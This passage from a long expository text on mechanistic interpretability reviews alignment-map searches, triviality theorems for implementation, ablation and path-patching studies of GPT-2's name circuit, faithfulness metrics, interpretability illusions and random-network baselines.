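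They began with distributed alignment search on 4,096 pairs of prompts for each of four tasks, keeping 512 pairs for testing. For example, they patched the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the model answered "December". They could patch the starting point and the amount added separately just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result just after it.

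| Task | Starting point | Amount added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These accuracies suggest where the model combines its inputs, but they don't show how, because a model that moved around a circle would also have a starting month, a number of steps and a result. Patching between tasks gives better evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the result from "six months after August" and patched it into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of such patches from months, the model gave the sum they predicted (14 in this example) or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum, although both would be the same point on a circle of months.

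They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that do much of the adding in all four tasks. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the rest of the MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suits counting in tens but not in twelves.

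The two-step account also explains the model's errors, even though Feucht and colleagues fitted their maps only to questions it had answered correctly. The model gets every question right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer goes past December, although moving around a circle should be equally easy in both cases. When the researchers patched from month questions the model had got wrong, the right sum appeared 63% of the time, so many of the errors seem to come from turning the sum into a month.

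The account is less complete in other places. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. They acknowledge that the weekday results are messy, because some experiments make sense only if Monday is 5, while others worked best with Saturday as 0. In ordinary addition, the low accuracies for the two inputs suggest that the model has already begun to mix them before layer 18's MLP, so describing that step as adding two separate numbers is less accurate than it is for months.

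Feucht and colleagues could run these tests because they already had two plausible algorithms to compare. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* objects that the method always requires a candidate algorithm in advance, which restricts it to tasks that someone can specify completely. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for judging whether a request is harmful. A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the digit a model carries when it adds. Patching the directions it found didn't support a simple account of how the model carries, but the model may still store the carried digit in a form the search couldn't find.

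## Proofs that almost any network runs any algorithm

If researchers can translate a network into any variables they like before comparing it with an algorithm, the two will almost always match, regardless of what the network does internally. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### A rock that runs a program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. The programs are finite-state automata, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, applies the argument to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can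 therefore give its condition in each minute a different name and pair the names with the automaton's states:

| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock counts as being in A when it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in B when it is in s2, s4 or s6. Under this translation the rock alternates between A and B, as the automaton does. With a different bottom row, the rock would follow a different automaton. John Searle claimed in 1992 that, by this sort of standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

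Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that theory implies that rocks have minds.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's table covers only what happened. A system that runs the automaton must go from A to B however it got into A, but if someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it would have entered a state that isn't in the table. An automaton may also have rules for states that don't come up in a particular run, such as "C leads to D", and the table gives no physical state for C. Putnam therefore matched only one trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states in a single run. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a real state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

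Bishop's 2002 reply, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that any open system implements such a trace over a finite period. That may be enough for an argument about minds, if what someone experiences depends only on what actually happens in their brain, but not for explaining a network, because researchers want to know what the network would do with other inputs.

### Clocks, dials and separate parts

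Chalmers also showed how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with one run of the automaton. If that run never reaches a state C, we pair C with the clock's starting state and the dial at a new setting, such as 2, then pair the clock's later states with the states that follow C. The object would then make every transition correctly, including those that would happen only if someone changed the dial. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

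Inputs make the task harder, but a memory of all past inputs is enough to solve it. This record determines which state any automaton would be in, so we can map each possible record to that state. Chalmers imagines one machine that prints zero whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime.

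Chalmers's solution is to describe computations as automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and it must respond correctly to every combination of the components' values. The prime tester might store the number in one region and the divisor it is trying in another. The machine with the input memory has no parts that interact in this way.

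Constructive abstraction has a similar requirement. But once researchers rotate the activations, a "separate part" is a direction rather than a region, and they have to decide which other translations to allow.

### The theorem for neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every invertible translation, even Chalmers's demands for counterfactuals and separate parts exclude almost nothing. They call the translation an alignment map. Their theorem concerns any network and any algorithm for the same task, and makes five assumptions:

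1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network has enough room. We can assign each of the algorithm's variables to its own neuron, in an order that fits the layers, and still have a neuron to spare in each layer.
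5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network's answer match the algorithm's after every interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The result resembles Chalmers's result about input memories, because assumption 2 supplies the memory and assumption 5 supplies the correct outputs.

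We can illustrate the proof with the same-or-different task and the algorithm that compares B1 (whether the first pair matches) with B2 (whether the second does). Coding each of the four objects as 0 or 1 gives 16 inputs. We can number these from 0 to 15 by reading them in binary, so 1000 is input 8 and 1100 is input 12. Suppose the layer we are studying has two neurons.

1. Rename the activations. Let the map turn the activations for input n into the pair (n, n). This is possible because each input has its own activations. Either coordinate alone now identifies the input.
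2. Assign the variable. Let the first coordinate stand for B1. To read B1, look up input n and check whether its first pair matches. This gives the right value for all 16 inputs.
3. Patch. Run the network on 1100, but take the first coordinate from 1000. The result is (8, 12), which no input produces.
4. Choose where the patch leads. The map has to turn (8, 12) back into real activations, and so far nothing determines which ones. The algorithm, with B1 from 1000 and B2 from 1100, answers "no". So let the map turn (8, 12) into unused activations from which the network answers "no". Assumption 3 guarantees that some exist.

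If we do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs, every patch gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. We can't run out of unused activations, because a small enough change to an activation vector leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many vectors lead to each answer. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer and covers infinitely many inputs. It needs Assumption 5 for runs without a patch, because the map then turns the activations into (n, n) and straight back, so the network has to produce the right answer by itself.

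Whoever builds the map compares B1 with B2 in step 4 and then picks activations that produce the right answer, so the network never has to make the comparison. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. A ReLU layer can lose information, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely loses none, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, which would violate assumption 3, but this seems rare in practice.

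### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to train three kinds of map. The simplest used individual neurons unchanged, the second was a rotation, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear maps.

The first experiment used a three-layer network trained on the same-or-different task. With a rotation, interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that checks each pair was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With the non-linear map, it was almost perfect in every layer. Whether the network appears to have stopped using the algorithm's variables by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

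They then tried networks with random weights. On the same-or-different task, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task about names. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that "Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to pick the right one. The non-linear map matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which don't learn the task even when fully trained.

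These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the same-or-different experiments, a random network can score well because every scored run includes a patch, which leaves out the ordinary runs where the network would do badly. Anyone who ran the network without patches would notice the problem at once. A network that solves the task by a different method is more worrying, because its ordinary runs would look fine.

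All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and computes the answer from that and the other three. Accuracy stayed at about 50% on the trained network, although a perfect map should exist if the theorem's assumptions hold. When the non-linear map was trained on 1,280,000 examples, it got no more than 55% of those same examples right, but with only 1,000 it got over 99% right. Sutter and colleagues think that the map was too small to learn such a complicated function. The network seems to keep the objects distinct, but by a small margin. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with different answers were about 0.09 apart, and for inputs with the same answer about 0.0003.

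Geiger, Harding and Icard take such failures as a sign that the maps in the theorem are gerrymandered and hard to find. That is a fair description of the maps for this algorithm, but those that matched the name algorithm to untrained models were evidently not too hard to train.

### Which maps should count?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits. For maps between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

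Researchers usually allow only linear maps, so the theorem no longer applies. Some evidence supports this restriction. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance, while the largest non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. But the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can supply part of the answer.

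Some networks also store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction indicates the symbol, and its order of magnitude indicates the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. This is weak evidence that there are none, since most of the research they cite looked only for variables stored linearly.

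Another option is to penalise complex maps. The map to (n, n) needs 240 separate choices, while the map for the hand-built same-or-different network needs only the rule "B1 is 1 when h1 = h2". Any sensible penalty would favour the rule. Real cases are less clear. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, simpler non-linear maps became accurate enough, until maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly. This distinguishes the trained model from its untrained version, but it doesn't establish how many layers are too many. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

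Testing a map on unseen inputs is more promising, provided that they differ enough from the training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map for the name task on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find their order. An ordinary test set, with new sentences but familiar names, didn't reveal this. However, failure on new names counts only against the map tested, and a different map might still show that the model uses the algorithm.

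Some philosophers would add that we shouldn't identify a coordinate with B1 unless we have independent reasons to think it represents whether the first pair matches. Such reasons are hard to find. Many philosophers believe that a state represents something because of its role in an algorithm. If they are right, a map loose enough to supply any algorithm also supplies the representations to go with it.

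Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that almost any network implements any algorithm, because the map does let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. They compare the theorem to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they let us infer something about a system's insides from its behaviour alone. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also want an explanation to predict how the network responds to new inputs and further training, which the map to (n, n) can't do. If we code one of the objects as 2, the table has no entry for the resulting activations, while the rule "h1 = h2" still applies.

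This seems right about new inputs, but they concede too much about old ones when they say it is hard to see what more we could ask for if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. To build the table, we must already know what the algorithm would answer after every patch and which activations lead to that answer. The resulting control does not explain how the network gets from the objects to its answer. Even if we cared only about the 16 inputs, it would still matter whether the network or the map compares the two pairs.

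### Changes of coordinates that do no harm

Some freedom in the choice of map is unavoidable, so it would help to know which differences between maps are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from an abstraction that holds exactly and stores each concept in its own block of coordinates. Two networks might learn the same blocks but use different coordinates inside them, and it isn't obvious that intervening on a block would mean the same thing in both.

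They prove that it does. Any invertible change within each block preserves the abstraction, even a non-linear one. So does reordering the coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks, though it may leave others intact.

The simplest harmful change involves two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 and each in its own block. It keeps x2 as y2 but replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are equal. This loses no information, since we can work out x1 from y1 and y2. But to set x1 to 0, we now have to copy the current value of y2 into y1, whereas before we only had to set one variable to a constant. We also need both y1 and y2 to read x1.

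According to this theorem, the problem comes from mixing the blocks, not from non-linearity itself. The map to (n, n) is an extreme case of mixing because each of its coordinates contains the whole input. But we can't use the theorem to judge whether the original abstraction was any good. If we start from the map to (n, n) and treat its coordinates as the blocks, harmless changes will preserve that abstraction just as faithfully.

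Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, networks that encode data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference network and ten others on the same kind of artificial data, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed it accurately. They then changed a concept in the reference network and carried the change over to the other four. The outputs were close to the correct ones, with normalised errors of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with 0.007 in the reference network. The conditions were favourable, because the networks' design matched the way the data had been generated and labelled examples of the concepts were available.

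*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks work in the same way without first naming an algorithm. With unrestricted maps, any two networks that meet the theorem's assumptions would share every algorithm for the task, so Sun and Toneva compare activations only up to linear transformations. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then check whether each network resembles the other's variants as closely as its own. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two sets of variants and near 0 if it always can.

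They tested this on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks use six methods, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, the average was 0.13 between Pythia models and OpenAI's GPT-2 models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. But models in a family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations alike even if they used different algorithms. The sorting and counting networks are better evidence, because variants of the same method had different architectures and weights.

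## What ablation and patching experiments can show

Most claims about circuits rest on simpler experiments than a search for an alignment map. Researchers remove a part of a model, find that the model can no longer do a task, and conclude that the part does that task. This conclusion combines claims about whether the part is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and what its function is. A part is necessary if the task fails without it, and sufficient if the task still works when everything else is removed. Its function is what it contributes, such as copying a word. Unplugging a computer stops it from playing chess, so the power cable is necessary for chess, but it isn't sufficient, and its function is to supply power, not to choose moves.

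### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this inference on a machine that engineers already understand. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a processor from early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game.

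If removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong. This reveals very little about its function and probably wouldn't help anyone predict its effect on a fourth game. The usual inference, that the transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, is wrong because transistors make up simple parts such as adders, and no transistor is specialised for a game. Perhaps Donkey Kong needs a certain operation when it starts and the other two games don't. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. People who study language models can get closer to this condition, because they can choose sentences that differ in only one respect.

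### How GPT-2 picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary". Later researchers gave the same task to Pythia models. A simple way to find the right name is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the other. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

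Ablating a head meant replacing its output with the head's average output over sentences from the same template that contained three different names. This average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice.

They then worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method replaces one head's output with its output on a three-name sentence, but only along direct routes to a chosen later part of the model. The other heads in between keep their normal values, which separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They first found the heads that directly affect the scores, then looked for the heads that directly affect those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

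| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | finds the first "John" from the second one and writes down its position |
| Induction | does the same by another route, using the record at "went" |
| S-Inhibition | carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
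| Name Mover | attends to "Mary" and copies it, which raises its score |
| Negative Name Mover | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | copies the name if someone ablates the Name Movers |

Wang and colleagues used evidence other than ablation to work out these functions. For each of the three Name Movers, they calculated what the head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

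They also tested what information the Duplicate Token and Induction heads pass on. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed the signal about the first "John"'s position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When they patched from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is. Ablation couldn't have shown this, because it removes both kinds of information.

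### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. To find F(C), Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit. They set three tests:

- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance.

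Completeness matters because a model may contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. If our proposed circuit includes only one of them, it is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that one in both the model and our proposed circuit, only the model can still do the task.

The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit also seemed complete when K was a random set of heads or a whole class. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the discrepancy, they found sets with discrepancies as high as 3.09, nearly the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody knew how to interpret them.

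A smaller circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the less complete one.

The researchers also left all the MLP layers in place. Ablating any one of them except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only if the MLPs are there too.

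### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers compensated for the loss. The researchers suspect that this ability comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

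An ablation that leaves the output unchanged therefore doesn't show that a head does nothing. Path patching had already shown that the Name Movers have large direct effects on the scores. It measures what they contribute when the model runs normally, because the backup heads keep their normal values and can't compensate. Ablation measures how well the model performs without the Name Movers, including any compensation by the backup heads.

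### What the replacement value changes

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with small changes in method. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose from around 87% to well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages.

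The circuit's score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real sentences the percentages varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit could match the model on average and still account poorly for many individual answers.

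Some of the variation arises because different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing the output with its average over three-name sentences leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to explain why the model says "Mary" rather than "John". This is an example of van Fraassen's point about contrasts. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation. Researchers can manage this problem by saying which contrast they mean. The variation between sentences is more serious, since describing the method more precisely doesn't reduce it.

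### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers now often find circuits automatically. One method, ACDC, removes each connection in a model that makes little difference to the output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used it on a copying task. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They made three attempts for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, and found 75 circuits.

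The circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest model, the average overlap, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 38.5% for two circuits from the same band and 36.6% for two from different bands. Someone who found one circuit for rare words and one for common words might conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

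But the differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The method found differences in both structure and function for these six.

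The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while those from common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. The pattern didn't recur in a grammar task. They didn't test for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

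They also found a problem with how people score circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections, so connections outside a circuit can account for most of its apparent success.

### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness score tests whether the parts outside a circuit matter, but not whether the parts inside do what the researcher thinks they do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher states what information each part carries, then replaces its activation with one from another input for which that information is the same.

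Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-Inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. We could test it as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John.
2. Replace the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence about other people, in which the repeated name is in the same position.
3. Replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those from unrelated sentences.
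4. Treat the other heads in the circuit in the same way, according to what the hypothesis says they carry.
5. Check whether the logit difference stays the same.

Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads also carry some information about the name itself, so we should expect the logit difference to fall. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Causal scrubbing has to handle each path from input to output separately, because a head may send information to several places and the hypothesis may differ for each one. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. A vague hypothesis can also pass too easily. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so performance can't fall.

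### Patching a pathway into use

Patching can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

p = x, q = 0, r = x

y = 2q + r

Only r passes the input on to the output. The output ignores p, and q could affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on x = 1, then (p, q, r) = (1, 0, 1). Patching from x = 5 along the direction halfway between p and q adds 2 to both, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though the patch leaves r unchanged. The difference between the inputs comes from p, and the patch changes the output through q, although p never affects q in a normal run.

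They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represents which name comes first, and looked in two places between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. One was an MLP layer that hadn't seemed important for the task, and the other was the residual stream. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
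|---|---|---|
| direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction works in all three versions. The MLP direction depends heavily on a part that can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer.

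Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They point out that the neuron r fails the same test. If we remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. They also think the search in the MLP failed, since it changed at most 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller effect can still matter, because several components contribute to the same signal and three effects of this size would change the answer.

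Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine direction can fail the test of removing the ignored part. But this doesn't explain the result for the whole MLP layer. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, we would expect patching all of it to weaken the right answer. The layer could carry the signal in two directions that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their results suggest.

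### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the problem doesn't require a direction that the output ignores. They trained a map to find an absurd rule in Pythia-1b, that a sentence's verb should be singular if its subject is a man and plural if its subject is a woman. The model doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The map combined the two, so patches from sentences about women made the model favour "are" over "is". The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

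The theorem that almost any network can be matched to any algorithm allows very complicated maps, but the maps used here were linear and only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

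A parasite is harder to recognise when the rule is plausible. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the ones column, so one might look for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that records whether to carry, and the map found a candidate. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such patches often worked. But when Sutter and colleagues ablated the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. With the same approach, they could also use the supposed carry variable to add or subtract numbers other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

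The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the network might have compensated for the ablation, so the high accuracy isn't conclusive by itself. They also looked at where the inputs lay in the two dimensions. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that controlled the output.

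### Finding a fact and editing it

One way to check where a model stores a fact is to edit that place and see whether the model's answers change. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by editing the output weights W of one MLP layer. After the edit, the layer turns its activations x into

Wx + (b · x)a

The vector b is chosen so that b · x is large when the text mentions, say, the Eiffel Tower, and the vector a pushes the model towards the new answer, such as "Rome".

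In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact did not predict where editing it would work. Edits could succeed even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. They point out that a successful edit at the expected place doesn't show that editing there is necessary or works better than editing elsewhere.

This may be because the edit formula adds a new answer to whatever the layer already produces, so the edit can work even if the layer doesn't produce the old one. Makelov and colleagues found that such edits in GPT-2 XL closely resemble interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the interventions almost stopped working. Every score was below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit therefore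 shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the model normally gets the answer from there.

### What a good set of interventions supports

A well-designed set of interventions can support the claim that, on a stated range of inputs, certain parts carry certain information to the output, and that this accounts for a measured share of the model's preference for one answer over another. The evidence for the Name Movers comes close to supporting such a claim. Path patching shows that they affect the scores directly, and their weights show that they copy names. When Wang and colleagues patched the signals from the S-Inhibition heads, the Name Movers attended more to "John", which also supports the order of the steps. This is more than Craver's mutual manipulability test requires.

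To test a claim about a direction, experimenters should also patch the whole component that contains it, to see whether the component has the same effect when its activations come from a real input. They should ablate the direction too and, if the model's behavior doesn't change, check whether other components are compensating. These tests wouldn't show that the description is unique, because another circuit might pass them too.

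A good explanation should also predict what happens on new kinds of input. If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the errors weren't caused simply by adding a sentence. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes the new inputs. The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account of the original sentences doesn't cover.

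## Tests on random networks and on networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can test methods for explaining networks, in addition to individual explanations. A method should find nothing in a network that has learned nothing, and should find the right algorithm in a network whose algorithm is already known.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scanner measures so many places that a few will fit almost any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't allow for this.

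*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, flexible alignment maps can fit an algorithm to an untrained model. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from a limited sample of a network's activity and another sample might have led them to a different explanation. They should therefore report its uncertainty and compare it with a null hypothesis. Researchers typically report interchange intervention accuracy without a margin of error, although it depends on a sample of input pairs and often on a search that involves chance.

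### Comparing a trained network with random ones

A simple null hypothesis is that a network with the same architecture and random weights would score just as well. To test it, researchers apply their method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

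The salmon study ran this test on probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can presumably learn by itself that "terrible" indicates a negative review. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random versions.

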